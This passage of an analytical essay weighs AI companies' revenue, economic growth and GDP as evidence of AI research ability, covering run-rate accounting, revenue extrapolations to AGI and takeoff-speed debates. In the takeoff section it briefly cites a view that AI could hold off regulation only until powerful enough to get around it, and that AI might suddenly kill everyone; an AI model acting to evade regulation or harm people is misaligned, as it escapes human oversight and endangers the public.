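Annualised revenue, or run rate, is a loose measure. A company can multiply one month's revenue by 12 or, as Forlini points out, extend a single day's revenue to a year. Anthropic annualises 28 days of usage charges and one month of subscriptions. A growing company's run rate is also well above its revenue over the past year. Anthropic ended 2025 with a run rate of $9 billion, but its revenue for the year was $4.6 billion.

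The companies also treat sales through cloud providers differently. When a customer buys access to Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, the provider bills the customer, keeps a fee and passes on the rest. Anthropic counts the full price as revenue and the fee as an expense. You and Bye say OpenAI counts only the part it receives, but Reuters' *OpenAI's Sep annualised revenue nears $50 billion, below earlier estimate* (2026) says OpenAI leaves out sales through partners such as Amazon and Google.

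The difference is large enough to determine which company has more revenue. Cloud sales made up 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*. In *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026), Reuters calculated that the cloud providers kept about 16 cents of each dollar of these sales in 2025. If both shares still held in October, Anthropic's $81 billion would be about $75 billion without the providers' share, and about $42 billion without any cloud sales, which is less than OpenAI's revenue.

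Attempts to put OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue on the same basis have caused a $20 billion mistake. In late September, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that OpenAI's run rate was nearing $70 billion, having grown more than 70% since the start of July. In October, OpenAI told investors that it was almost $50 billion. Investors had added 70% to an August figure of $40 billion, according to Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap*. Because the 70% was measured from the start of July, they counted the growth between then and August twice. The $40 billion was an attempt to restate OpenAI's revenue by Anthropic's method, according to Asianet Newsable's *MSFT, ORCL, NVDA, QQQ In Focus*, which cites the *Financial Times*. If the $50 billion and the 70% are both right, OpenAI's run rate at the start of July was about $29 billion.

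The August total from You and Bye may therefore be slightly too high. If OpenAI's own method gave $35 billion that month, the two companies' revenue was growing 6.9-fold a year instead of 7.5-fold. Revenue grew quickly by any of these methods, and the exact rate matters little.

### From sales to research

The argument from high revenue is that customers pay for AI because it does useful work for them. Useful work takes ability, so rising revenue means rising ability. On this argument, that ability is general, so a system that sells very well is probably also good at research.

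Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calls revenue a favourite "benchmark" because it is the hardest to game. A developer can train a model on questions that resemble a test, but it can't easily make thousands of companies keep paying for something useless. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* reports that the number of organisations paying Anthropic $100,000 or more annually has grown from under 1,000 to almost 12,000 in a year. Usage charges brought in $3.8 billion of Anthropic's $4.6 billion revenue in 2025. Customers who pay for usage can cut back as soon as the system stops helping, while people often forget to cancel a subscription.

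However, revenue from charging for use can also rise because a model is inefficient. Customers pay by the token, a small piece of text that a model reads or writes, and agents use far more tokens than chatbots do. An agent that needs ten attempts at a task earns its maker roughly ten times as much as one that succeeds on the first attempt, at least until the customer notices. Some customers are also still finding out whether AI helps them, so their first year of spending reflects the benefits they hope for, and only later renewals are evidence that they got them.

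Even when the work is clearly useful, its price may be far below its value. In Todd's example, an agent can do a coding task for about $0.30 that would take a person an hour and cost $30, so the AI company collects 1% of what the work used to cost. Todd expects price to be below value more often than above it, because AI companies compete with models that anyone can download. OpenAI cut the prices of some models in 2026 to compete with cheaper ones, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI's annualised revenue crosses $40 billion as AI growth accelerates*. If prices fall faster than use grows, revenue can drop while models improve.

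The effects of ability, price and popularity are easier to separate if revenue is written as a product:

revenue = customers × tasks per customer × price per task

If a better model attracts twice as many customers, and each gives it three times as many tasks at half the price per task, revenue triples. Revenue also triples if an unchanged model reaches three times as many customers at the same price, because people have heard about it or their employers have approved it. Revenue growth from this second process, called diffusion, is not evidence that the model has improved.

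You and Bye think both better models and wider adoption have been important to revenue growth. If models stopped improving, they expect revenue would almost certainly keep growing for a while as more people started using existing models. They also say growth has come in bursts. OpenAI earned about $28 million in 2022, but its run rate passed $1 billion in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Growth then slowed to threefold in 2024. Coding agents may have caused a similar burst when they became reliable enough for everyday use, around the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025.

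Such bursts make revenue a poor measure of how much ability has grown. If companies will only use an agent that gets at least 90% of their tasks right, an improvement from 60% to 85% adds almost no revenue, while one from 85% to 92% makes all of them potential customers. An AI company could partly separate progress from diffusion by publishing how much its existing customers spend before and after it releases a new model. This would exclude spending by new customers, but existing customers may also spend more because they are still learning what to do with the product.

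Another problem is that a single company's revenue can grow because it gains market share. Anthropic more than tripled its run rate in the first quarter of 2026, a pace of more than 81-fold a year (3 × 3 × 3 × 3). Some of that growth came from overtaking OpenAI. Todd asked in the spring whether Anthropic would keep growing about tenfold a year once it was the larger company, or slow to OpenAI's three- or fourfold pace. Between the end of July and the end of October, its run rate rose by a quarter, a pace of about 2.4-fold a year.

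METR studied Anthropic during almost exactly these months and concluded that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before. Revenue growth was slowing while the growth of ability, as far as anyone can measure it, was speeding up. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz offers some ordinary reasons for the slowdown. Users disliked several of Anthropic's models, OpenAI had released a strong competitor, and some people claim that AI use is seasonally low in the third quarter. METR's evidence also included three models that Anthropic was not yet selling. None of these explanations reflects badly on Anthropic's researchers, but together they show that quarterly revenue follows ability only loosely.

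Revenue is even weaker evidence of research ability than of useful work. Much of Anthropic's growth comes from businesses that use Claude to write software and handle office work, and Bloomberg's sources credited OpenAI's growth partly to its coding tools. Writing software is a large part of AI research, so this revenue is some evidence that AI can help build better AI. It is weaker evidence about research in biology or mathematics. It is also mostly evidence that AI can carry out tasks customers have defined, and the agents tested by Kirgis and colleagues failed at the parts of research that nobody had defined for them.

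October and November 2026 allow an unusually direct comparison of OpenAI's research output with its revenue. In those months it published hundreds of mathematical results, including the exponent of matrix multiplication, and outside researchers credited GPT-6.2 Astra with the main ideas of a new algorithm for minimum spanning trees. OpenAI's revenue run rate didn't grow over the same period, and it ended November about 20% below the company's own expectations. According to Forlini's summary, the *Wall Street Journal* partly blamed the poor reception of GPT-6.2. One early tester "genuinely hated" parts of it and preferred an Anthropic model for coding.

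Two months is a short time, and customers couldn't buy the model that wrote October's manuscripts. They could buy GPT-6.2 Astra, though, and the qualities that made it valuable to three computer scientists didn't make it popular with programmers. Customers care about speed, price, tone and how well a model follows instructions. A researcher with a hard problem may accept a model that does poorly on all four.

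### "If you're so smart, why aren't you rich?"

People also treat a lack of wealth as evidence of a lack of ability. The economist Deirdre McCloskey built a 1990 book, *If You're So Smart*, around the question of why clever people aren't rich. McCloskey criticized, among others, experts who claim to predict markets, since anyone who could do so would trade on the predictions instead of selling advice. Applied to AI, the argument is that superhuman research would be worth a fortune, its owner would collect that fortune, and the money would be visible by now.

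OpenAI and Anthropic have a combined revenue run rate of $131 billion, but this is weak evidence of research ability because customers pay them to do tasks, and hardly anyone pays them for discoveries. A sceptic could also reasonably ask why a company that had the best researcher in the world would sell access to it instead of keeping it for its own use.

Some excellent research, such as a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, wouldn't be worth a fortune. But a system that outperformed human researchers in every field would also find drugs, materials and faster software, and a few such results could be worth billions of dollars. The claim that superior research would be worth a lot of money is therefore plausible for a general researcher, but not for one that excels only at mathematics.

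The claim that the owner would collect the value is harder to defend. Nordhaus estimated that innovators keep only about 2.2% of what their innovations are worth, and OpenAI gave its theorems away. Competition between AI companies reduces the owner's share further. Suppose AI takes over research work that people are now paid $500 billion a year to do, and does it for 3% of that price, roughly the figure Redwood Research estimated for tasks at a model's time horizon. The AI companies would collect $15 billion a year, about a ninth of what OpenAI and Anthropic already earn. AI could therefore replace a huge amount of research labour without an obvious change in the companies' accounts.

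This calculation assumes that competition keeps prices close to cost. A company with a research system that nobody else can match could charge much more, perhaps nearly the wages of the people the system replaced. Low revenue is therefore better evidence against one company having a large secret lead than against AI companies in general having capable systems.

Most research takes years to pay off, and most of the AI discoveries that people cite date from 2026, so they may not have had time to earn money. The sceptic's argument is stronger for discoveries that pay quickly, because an AI that found better trading strategies or cheaper ways to run data centres could earn money within weeks.

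Revenue also comes only from models that customers can use. An unreleased model wrote OpenAI's October manuscripts. OpenAI cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model failed the company's safety standards, so Astra earned nothing from customers, however capable it was. If the gap between the best internal model and the best public one grows, revenue will increasingly reflect the abilities of older systems.

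The best answer to McCloskey's question may be that AI companies use their research systems on AI. In Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic's core business plan is to "close the loop", meaning that its AI systems would improve their successors, and the company warns in its prospectus that it will lose to its rivals if it fails. This work appears in the accounts as a cost. Suppose a laboratory could earn $10 billion a year by using all its computing power to serve customers. If it uses a third of that power for research agents, it gives up about $3.3 billion of revenue a year. Better agents make this trade more attractive, so improving research ability could reduce revenue for a time.

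The sceptic can reply that investors would then value the company highly, because a share price includes expected future profits. Investors clearly do expect a lot from Anthropic. It sought a valuation of about $2 trillion before it sold shares to the public in November, and by early December the shares were trading 45% above their initial price. But New Constructs, an independent research firm, put the company's worth at $150 billion, less than a thirteenth of the valuation Anthropic sought. A share price also combines guesses about AI's abilities with guesses about competition, regulation and the cost of chips. Anthropic has committed itself to $900.9 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, so two investors who agree on how good its AI will be could still disagree on whether the company will make money.

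McCloskey's question is still useful for claims like the ones it was first aimed at. Anyone who says that an AI system can predict share prices better than any trading firm should have to explain why they sell access to it for $20 a month. The argument also counts against the claim that AI already does most commercial research better and more cheaply than people do, because if that were true, companies would be switching to it very fast. It gives almost no reason to doubt that AI can prove hard theorems.

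### Extending the line

Some forecasters have used revenue to predict when AI will be able to do nearly everything. If AI companies ever earned an amount similar to the output of today's world economy, their systems would presumably be doing most of the world's work. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) sets out the method, which needs only the current revenue and its growth:

years needed = log(target ÷ current revenue) ÷ log(yearly growth factor)

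In December 2025 the group extrapolated from revenue of about $20 billion, growing 4.1-fold a year, to a target of $100 trillion. The target is 5,000 times the starting revenue, so reaching it at that rate would take six years, until around the end of 2031.

The same calculation with figures for October 2026 gives very different dates depending on the growth rate. Starting from $131 billion, revenue would reach $100 trillion in mid-2030 if it grew sixfold a year, in late 2032 if it grew threefold and in 2036 if it only doubled. Growth has been close to both of the higher rates within the past year. A similar calculation by You and Bye isn't meant as a forecast, and they call it very naive. They use it to argue that either growth slows within about six years or AI reshapes the whole economy.

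The AI Futures Project gives revenue some weight but prefers to extrapolate AI abilities. It wrote that revenue trends change all the time, and that it would rather predict what drives the changes. It was also unsure what level of revenue would correspond to artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that can do almost any intellectual work a person can.

A reader objected that revenue seemed the better measure, because companies can't game it as easily as a test, and income on the scale of the world economy is a much clearer threshold than any test score. Eli Lifland replied that extrapolating OpenAI's revenue gives a different date for AGI than extrapolating Nvidia's. Lifland's main objection was to assuming constant growth, because the growth of successful start-ups usually slows sharply as they get larger. Using the record of earlier fast-growing companies is no better,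 because none of them grew to the size of the world economy, so the method would predict that AGI never arrives. To estimate how growth will change, a forecaster has to think about what AI will be able to do, which the revenue method was supposed to avoid.

Another participant suggested watching for growth that stays fast for unusually long. Most companies find one successful product and then sell it to more people. If AI companies kept more than doubling their revenue at around $100 billion a year, they would probably be producing a series of successful products, each more capable than the last. Looking for this pattern is a better use of the figures than extrapolating the trend, because selling one product to more people can't easily explain such growth. By October the two companies had passed $100 billion combined and were still growing about threefold a year, though OpenAI's standstill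 in the autumn is evidence against this pattern.

Daniel Kokotajlo mostly agreed with Lifland but didn't think the two methods differed much, and said that a forecast would ideally use a weighted mix of both. In August 2026 the group added revenue to its model. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* uses it as one of two new ways to estimate when AI will automate coding. The model tracks "effective compute", which is computing power adjusted for improvements in how well developers use it. Revenue and uplift each help to estimate how much effective compute is needed to automate coding, and another part of the model predicts how automated coding speeds up AI research.

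Forecasts based on revenue have the same weakness as those based on time horizon, because someone has to guess how much an AI company would earn by the time its AI had automated coding. The forecasters trust uplift more. They subtract 1 from the uplift, since an uplift of 1 means no benefit, then estimate how long the result takes to double and extend the trend.

Using revenue to forecast a coding milestone is more reasonable than using it to forecast AGI, because coding tools are a large part of what customers buy. But the forecasters' largest recent revision had little to do with revenue. In November, Lifland and colleagues moved their dates much earlier because of METR's estimate of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, which they calculated was five months ahead of the schedule in their *AI 2027* scenario. Anthropic had just had a quarter of slower growth, so a forecast based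 on revenue alone would have given later dates.

### A definition of AGI in dollars

Microsoft and OpenAI once made profit their official test of AGI. OpenAI's charter describes AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, and Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology were originally supposed to end when OpenAI's board decided that the company had built AGI. Microsoft, which had invested billions of dollars, wanted a harder test. According to documents that *The Information* described in December 2024, the companies agreed in 2023 that OpenAI would reach AGI only when it had systems that could generate about $100 billion in profits, the most that its early investors could receive.

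This definition made sense in a contract because it protected Microsoft's return, and because profits are easier to check than intelligence. But it was a very poor measure of ability. A company could meet it by selling advertisements next to a mediocre chatbot, yet fall short after building a brilliant AI scientist if it gave the discoveries away. OpenAI has since proved results that mathematicians had sought for decades, yet Forlini cites a report that the company expects to spend $45 billion more than it takes in this year. The words "capable of" also left room for dispute, because the parties could have argued about what a system might earn before it had earned anything.

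In October 2025 the companies replaced the profit test with an independent panel of experts, which would have to confirm any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI. Microsoft kept its rights to OpenAI's models until 2032, including models developed after AGI. The panel would have faced the same difficulties as other expert reviewers, and far more money would have depended on its verdict. In April 2026 the companies changed the terms again. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft now run until 2030, up to a cap, regardless of its technological progress, so their end no longer depends on profits or a panel's verdict on AGI.

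### A tripling and a theorem

This example uses invented probabilities to compare revenue with a scientific result as evidence of research ability. Suppose a reader in January 2026 thinks there is a 20% chance that the best AI systems can do original research as well as leading specialists in at least one field. Over the next year, the reader watches whether the revenue of AI companies triples and whether AI proves a famous conjecture.

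Revenue had at least tripled in each of the two previous years, so it was fairly likely to do so again even if the claim is false. A famous proof was unlikely in any one year even if the claim is true, and almost impossible if it is false.

| What happens within the year | Chance if the claim is true | Chance if it is false | Likelihood ratio | Reader's probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
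| Revenue triples | 70% | 50% | 1.4 | 26% |
| Revenue does not triple | 30% | 50% | 0.6 | 13% |
| AI proves a famous conjecture | 20% | 0.5% | 40 | 91% |
| AI proves no famous conjecture | 80% | 99.5% | 0.8 | 17% |

The proof is much stronger evidence than the tripling of revenue. But if neither happens, revenue's failure to triple lowers the reader's confidence slightly more than the lack of a proof does, because the reader had more reason to expect the tripling.

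Once several famous proofs have appeared, the reader accepts the claim and considers a harder one, that AI can do most of a researcher's job in most fields. Suppose the reader gives this harder claim a 25% chance. Another famous proof is now likely either way, say 90% if the harder claim is true and 80% if it is false, so seeing one raises the probability only to 27%. Another tripling of revenue, again 70% likely if the claim is true and 50% if it is false, would raise it from 25% to 32%. Revenue is now the better evidence, mainly because the earlier proofs have already established what proofs can show.

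A breakdown of the revenue would be more informative than either. Suppose drug companies, chip makers and engineering firms tripled their spending on AI for their own research and renewed their contracts after a year of use. If the chance of this were 40% when the harder claim is true and 10% when it is false, the likelihood ratio would be 4, and the reader's probability that the claim is true would rise from 25% to 57%.

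## What economic growth shows about research ability

Some forecasters have looked for signs of AI progress in economic growth. Ajeya Cotra defined "transformative AI" as software that would make the world economy grow ten times as fast if people used it wherever it was profitable. The world economy grows by about 3% a year, which doubles it in about 23 years. At 30% a year, it would double in less than three. Kokotajlo wrote in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020) that this seemed to have become the standard definition, and argued that growth is an overrated measure of AI progress.

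Growth is attractive as a measure because governments already calculate it and no developer can train a model to score well on it. But AI can affect growth only after people use it across the economy, and research is a small part of the economy.

### Doubling in four years or in one

"Takeoff" is the period in which AI goes from having little influence on the world to having an overwhelming one. In *Takeoff speeds*, AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2018) defined takeoff as slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. He expected a slow takeoff because a slightly worse version of a technology is easier to build than the technology itself, so someone will build the worse version first. He argued that AI slightly weaker than the most powerful kind would already transform the economy. He also considered growth a good indicator of AI's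 other effects, including military ones.

A takeoff that is slow by this test can still feel very sudden. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* imagines that AI can fully replace human workers and that its output triples every year. If human output stays at 100, the economy develops like this:

| Year | AI output | Total output | Growth over the year before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 101.2 | |
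| 2 | 3.7 | 103.7 | 2.4% |
| 3 | 11.1 | 111.1 | 7% |
| 4 | 33.3 | 133.3 | 20% |
| 5 | 100 | 200 | 50% |
| 6 | 300 | 400 | 100% |

Total output almost doubles between years 1 and 5, and a little ordinary growth in human output would make it a full doubling, so takeoff counts as slow. But in year 2, four years before the economy doubles in twelve months, AI adds only 2.4% to output, which economists could mistake for an unusually good year.

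### Why output may move last

Kokotajlo wanted to predict the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. The main argument is that new AI abilities could cause both faster growth and a point of no return, each after a delay. Growth is therefore a good guide to the point of no return only if much the same abilities cause both, with similar delays. Kokotajlo compares forecasting AI from economic growth to forecasting fossil fuel use from global temperatures. The same reasoning applies to research, since a discovery and its effect on output can be years apart.

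Economic growth and research may also require different abilities. Kokotajlo suggests that AI might have to automate about 30% of human tasks to accelerate world output, and that automating fewer might be enough to gain political or military power. Fewer may also be enough for research, at least in a field such as mathematics, where most of the work is thinking.

A system that costs $1 million a day to run can't profitably replace office workers, but a political faction might pay that much for a brilliant strategist, and a company might pay it for a few days of outstanding research. New AI abilities tend to appear first in expensive systems, so they may affect research and politics well before they affect ordinary jobs.

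Even a cheap system takes time to change the economy, because companies have to design new products, build factories and compete with established firms. *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, another version of the essay, adds a suggestion by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, that regulation could hold back AI's economic effects until AI is powerful enough to get around it. Meanwhile, research tools might go through several generations before the economy finishes adopting the first generation's inventions. In one of Kokotajlo's scenarios, annual growth jumps from 3% to 300% with no period at 30% in between.

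Governments could also keep the best AI research secret during a cold war, so that very little of it reached the market.

Kokotajlo's historical example is European colonialism. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies and dominated the oceans, although growth in world output did not speed up much until around 1850. Christiano replied in the comments that growth in the leading countries had already changed by then. Britain's population grew by 0.14% a year between 1000 and 1500, which was already fast for the time, and by 0.39% a year over the next two centuries. Kokotajlo agreed that the output of the most advanced countries is a better measure than world output, and that the example supported the argument less than it had seemed to.

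Christiano still expects growth to accelerate first. According to Kokotajlo's later account, Christiano's reason is that AI products take much less time to develop than earlier inventions did, so companies can deploy one and profit from it before a much better one exists. Another commenter pointed to the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who write that technologies such as the steam engine and the computer can reduce output at first, because businesses have to reorganise around them. Yudkowsky went further in a 2021 discussion with Christiano, saying he expected growth to stay at around 5% a year until AI suddenly killed everyone.

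Critics also told Kokotajlo that if powerful AI were close, AI should already have major economic uses, so the lack of them was at least some evidence that powerful AI was far away. Kokotajlo replied that the stock-market value of the leading AI projects would be a significantly better measure than world output. Share prices can rise as soon as investors expect an effect, though many other things also affect them.

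*What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* predicts that AI will automate AI research before it automates the wider economy. It gives about a 50% chance that AI will go from being able to do 20% of the economy's cognitive tasks to all of them in less than three years. The chance that AI will go from being able to do 20% of AI research to all of it in less than three years is lower, about 30%, because that transition starts earlier.

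Christiano and Kokotajlo both expect a delay between ability and growth, though they disagree about how long it will be. Normal growth in 2026 is therefore weak evidence about the research abilities that AI systems gained that year.

### What GDP leaves out

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the market value of the final goods and services a country produces in a year. It leaves out most of the benefit people get from free things, such as the theorems OpenAI gave away.

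GDP includes spending on research, but statisticians mostly value research at its cost. A proof that took $1,000 of computing adds about $1,000 to GDP, whether it is trivial or settles a famous problem. If AI halves the cost of the same research, this part of GDP shrinks before any adjustment for prices. Statisticians also have difficulty recording improvements in quality. They try to correct for better computers, but a medicine that cures twice as many patients at the same price may count as the same medicine.

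John Wentworth argues in an essay on GDP growth curves that even a huge jump in AI could leave the growth curve looking smooth. Economists calculate real growth by valuing the output of different years at the same prices. If AI makes some goods almost free, those goods have almost no weight at the new prices, so measured growth mainly reflects whatever AI hasn't made cheaper.

A hypothetical economy produces only data analyses and haircuts. In each of two years, AI makes analyses 100 times cheaper and people buy three times as many. The price and number of haircuts don't change.

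| Year | Analyses | Price of an analysis | Haircuts | Price of a haircut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | $10 | 100 | $10 |
| 2 | 300 | $0.10 | 100 | $10 |
| 3 | 900 | $0.001 | 100 | $10 |

The growth rate depends on which prices an economist uses:

| Prices used | Growth from year 1 to 2 | Growth from year 2 to 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 100% | 150% |
| Year 3 | 0.02% | 0.06% |
| Both years being compared | 43% | 2.9% |

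The economy grows fivefold in two years at year 1 prices, but hardly at all at year 3 prices. The last row uses American statisticians' method, a geometric average of growth at the earlier year's prices and growth at the later year's. By this measure, the economy booms in the first year, when analyses still make up half of all spending. The second year's technical advance is just as large but adds only 2.9%, because analyses have already fallen to 3% of spending.

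Wentworth's conclusion is therefore too strong when the price of something people spend a lot on first collapses, because official figures would partly capture that collapse. It is right about later improvements to the same product. It also matters a great deal for research, which is only about 3% of the economy to begin with.

Measuring output at old prices can also mislead. In reply to Wentworth, another writer imagined that someone invents a way to make caviar very cheaply and a car that runs on it. Measured at today's prices, output would soar because caviar is expensive now, but life would be much the same.

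### Building data centres

Spending on AI is easier to find in GDP figures than anything AI has discovered. In September 2025, the Harvard economist Jason Furman calculated that without investment in data centres and information-processing technology, American GDP would have grown at an annual rate of 0.1% in the first half of that year (Lichtenberg, 2025, *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1% in the first half*). Many people concluded that AI was supporting the American economy.

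That conclusion does not account for imports. GDP counts only what a country produces, so statisticians subtract imported goods from total spending. In an example from The Spokesman-Review's *This economic idea transfixed Wall Street and Washington*, a shop buys a Chinese sofa for $500 and sells it for $1,000, which adds only about $500 to American GDP. Computer equipment, much of it made in Asia, makes up roughly three quarters of the cost of an AI data centre. Removing investment from GDP without removing the related imports makes the rest of the economy look weaker than it was. Economists at Goldman Sachs put the contribution of AI investment to American growth in 2025 at "basically zero".

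Furman (2026) later made a fuller estimate in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, using the US Federal Reserve's forecasting model. It compared the actual economy with one in which spending on computers, communications equipment and data centres had stayed on its 2015–2022 trend. By the third quarter of 2026, this spending was above trend by 1.3% of GDP, but imported equipment accounted for about 1 percentage point of that. Data centres had raised GDP by only about 0.3%.

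The boom in AI companies' shares also made people richer and so more willing to spend. Including this effect, Furman's estimate rises to about 0.6%. Both figures measure how much larger the economy has become since the boom began in mid-2024, not how much faster it grows each year. The Federal Reserve also tends to raise interest rates when demand is high, which discourages other investment, such as housing.

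Economic growth from building data centres is not evidence of what AI discovers. If two companies each build a $10 billion data centre with the same equipment, construction adds the same amount to GDP for both, even if one company uses its data centre to look for new medicines and the other leaves its switched off. Investment does show that companies expect AI to be valuable, and they may know something about their own systems that outsiders don't. But they could be planning to sell office software or advertising rather than do research, and they could be wrong.

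Economists use productivity to measure whether AI has made the economy better at producing things. Furman believes AI has begun to raise it slightly, but calls the signs "debatable and not large" and leaves them out of the simulation. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Federal Reserve staff, also finds that AI's effect on overall productivity has been small. American productivity growth has risen in recent years, but mostly for reasons that predate generative AI. The same paper says AI already appears to be speeding up research, citing the Navier–Stokes proof as an example. Carollo, Crane and colleagues see no contradiction between faster research and a small overall effect so far, and they expect AI eventually to have a large and lasting effect on productivity.

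CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* gives one reason for caution about the recent rise in output per hour, which was about 2.5% over the year to early 2026. Output per hour can rise because companies buy more machines or work their staff and equipment harder. A measure from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco that removes both effects grew by just 0.07%. A single year of such data is too noisy to show that AI added nothing, but it doesn't support the claim that AI has already transformed the economy.

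### Research or everything else

Even if AI makes the economy grow much faster, research may not be the reason. In *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, Erdil and Barnett estimate from American growth since 1988 that research causes only about a fifth of growth in output per hour. Output per hour rose by about 1.9% a year. In official estimates, private companies' research accounts for about 0.2 percentage points of this, and Erdil and Barnett attribute a similar amount to public research, including its benefits to other people. Together, that is 0.4 of the 1.9 points, or 21%. About half of the growth came from more and better equipment, and the rest from sources such as better management and learning on the job.

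Erdil and Barnett also compare how much output responds to labour and to research. They put this response, called an elasticity, at about 0.6 for labour and a fifth of that, or 0.12, for research. If AI doubled the effective supply of labour, output would rise by about 50% (a factor of 2^0.6), while doubling the amount of research would raise it by only about 9% (a factor of 2^0.12). The economy also spends around 20 times as much on labour in general as on labour for research.

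The research figure is the most debatable. Bloom and colleagues assume that research causes all the growth in total productivity (output per unit of labour and equipment combined). Erdil and Barnett calculate that this assumption would raise the elasticity for research to about 0.3. That is still half the figure for labour, so their conclusion holds, but by a much smaller margin.

Their second argument is that AI will take over many routine jobs before it can do all of a researcher's job, which takes much more than reasoning. They judged that reasoning alone would let AI do only six of the 14 tasks that an American survey lists for medical scientists, including just one of the five most important. The other eight require handling samples, using equipment or directing studies.

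*Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D*, a forum post that summarises and criticises their article, gives several reasons why AI research could still be automated early. AI researchers are highly paid, so even an expensive system could be worth using in their place. Mistakes also matter less in research than in work such as surgery, because a researcher with 99 bad ideas and one excellent one may do very well. Regulation rarely prevents companies from automating their own research, and AI companies know this work better than any other. The post also argues that research on chips and weapons could determine which countries are powerful, even if ordinary automation contributes more to growth.

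Another objection is that people value some discoveries, such as a cure for cancer, far more than their effect on GDP would indicate. In the comments on a copy of *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, one of its authors replies that the claim concerns research alone, not technological progress as a whole. New technology also depends on factories, infrastructure and the workers who put it to use. This narrower claim is easier to defend, but it offers little evidence of how important a discovery is.

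Events in 2026 favor the critics on whether gains in research or in the wider economy come first. AI has solved famous mathematical problems and probably sped up research at Anthropic, while its effect on national productivity is still hard to find. But Erdil and Barnett's second argument is weakest in mathematics and software, because they need almost no physical work, and it still looks strong in medicine.

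Their first argument also shows how the economy could grow quickly without superior research. An AI system that did accounting, customer service and factory work at a tenth of the usual cost could greatly increase output without producing any original ideas. Conversely, a system that outperformed every mathematician might have no visible effect on growth for decades.

### One slow step

Economists disagree about how much faster growth could become partly because they disagree about how much AI will speed up research. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, compare two well-known positions. Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise GDP by at most 0.9% in total over ten years. He left out any revolution in science because he considered one unlikely within that time. Charles Jones has explored a future in which AI speeds up invention and the economy grows by perhaps 10% a year.

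Jones has since emphasised what he calls weak links, the tasks that hold back everything else. In a model he built with Christopher Tonetti, automation makes output only 4% higher after 20 years and 19% higher after 40 than it would be under steady growth. Jones observes in *AI and Our Economic Future* that a desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as people had in the 1970s, but nobody is 100 million times as productive.

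Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, applies the same idea to research itself. The model has three main ingredients: the share of research tasks that AI can do, how well it does them, and how strongly the remaining tasks hold back the whole. With the strength of bottlenecks that Jones considers typical, the limit on progress is simple:

greatest possible speedup = 1 ÷ (remaining share of spending)²

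The remaining share is the part of today's research budget that pays for tasks AI has not improved. Suppose AI becomes infinitely good at tasks that now take a third of the budget. Removing those tasks makes research 1.5 times as fast, as in Amdahl's law. The laboratory can then move the money it spent on them to the remaining tasks, which speeds up research by another factor of 1.5, for a total of 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25.

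About two thirds of research spending goes to people and one third to equipment, buildings and materials. Jones's examples start from there:

| Tasks at which AI becomes infinitely good | Remaining share of spending | Greatest possible speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Half of the non-human tasks | 5/6 | 1.44 |
| All of the non-human tasks | 2/3 | 2.25 |
| These and a quarter of human tasks | 1/2 | 4 |
| These and half of human tasks | 1/3 | 9 |
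| These and 90% of human tasks | 1/15 | 225 |

If people still have to do half of their present research tasks, AI can't make research ten times as fast, however capable it is. Once AI does more than half, each further task it takes over speeds up research considerably. The number of tasks AI can do therefore matters more than how well it does any one of them.

These limits vary by field. In pure mathematics, where nearly all the work is thinking, a superhuman system could multiply progress enormously. In drug development, it would still have to wait for experiments and trials. The strength of the bottlenecks is also uncertain. Jones relies on an earlier study of how different people's contributions combine in hundreds of fields, but contributions from machines may combine differently. Agrawal and colleagues instead multiply productivity at four stages of research, from choosing a question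 to testing the answer, so a tenfold improvement at one stage makes the whole process ten times as productive, with no upper limit on such gains.

Jones supports the stricter version with an example from economics. A computer can do a calculation in a minute that would take him a lifetime by hand, but economists aren't learning about the economy millions of times faster than they used to. This is good evidence against the multiplying formula, at least for tools that speed up one narrow task.

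A second bottleneck lies between research and the economy. Suppose output depends equally on software and construction, and bottlenecks between them are as strong as those within research. If software becomes 225 times as productive and construction stays the same, output doesn't quite double. Very fast research in a few fields could therefore have only a modest effect on growth.

A modest effect would also take a long time to detect. If AI multiplied productivity growth by 1.44, the lowest factor in the table, growth would rise from about 1.8% a year to 2.6%. Jones calculates that people would be about 50 times as rich after 150 years at the higher rate. But if growth varies from year to year with a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points, economists would need about 28 years of data to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

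Growth of 10% a year in a rich country would be obvious much sooner, and it would be strong evidence that AI can do a large share of paid work. It would still be uncertain whether AI was also doing better research, because if Erdil and Barnett are right, most of that growth would come from ordinary jobs.
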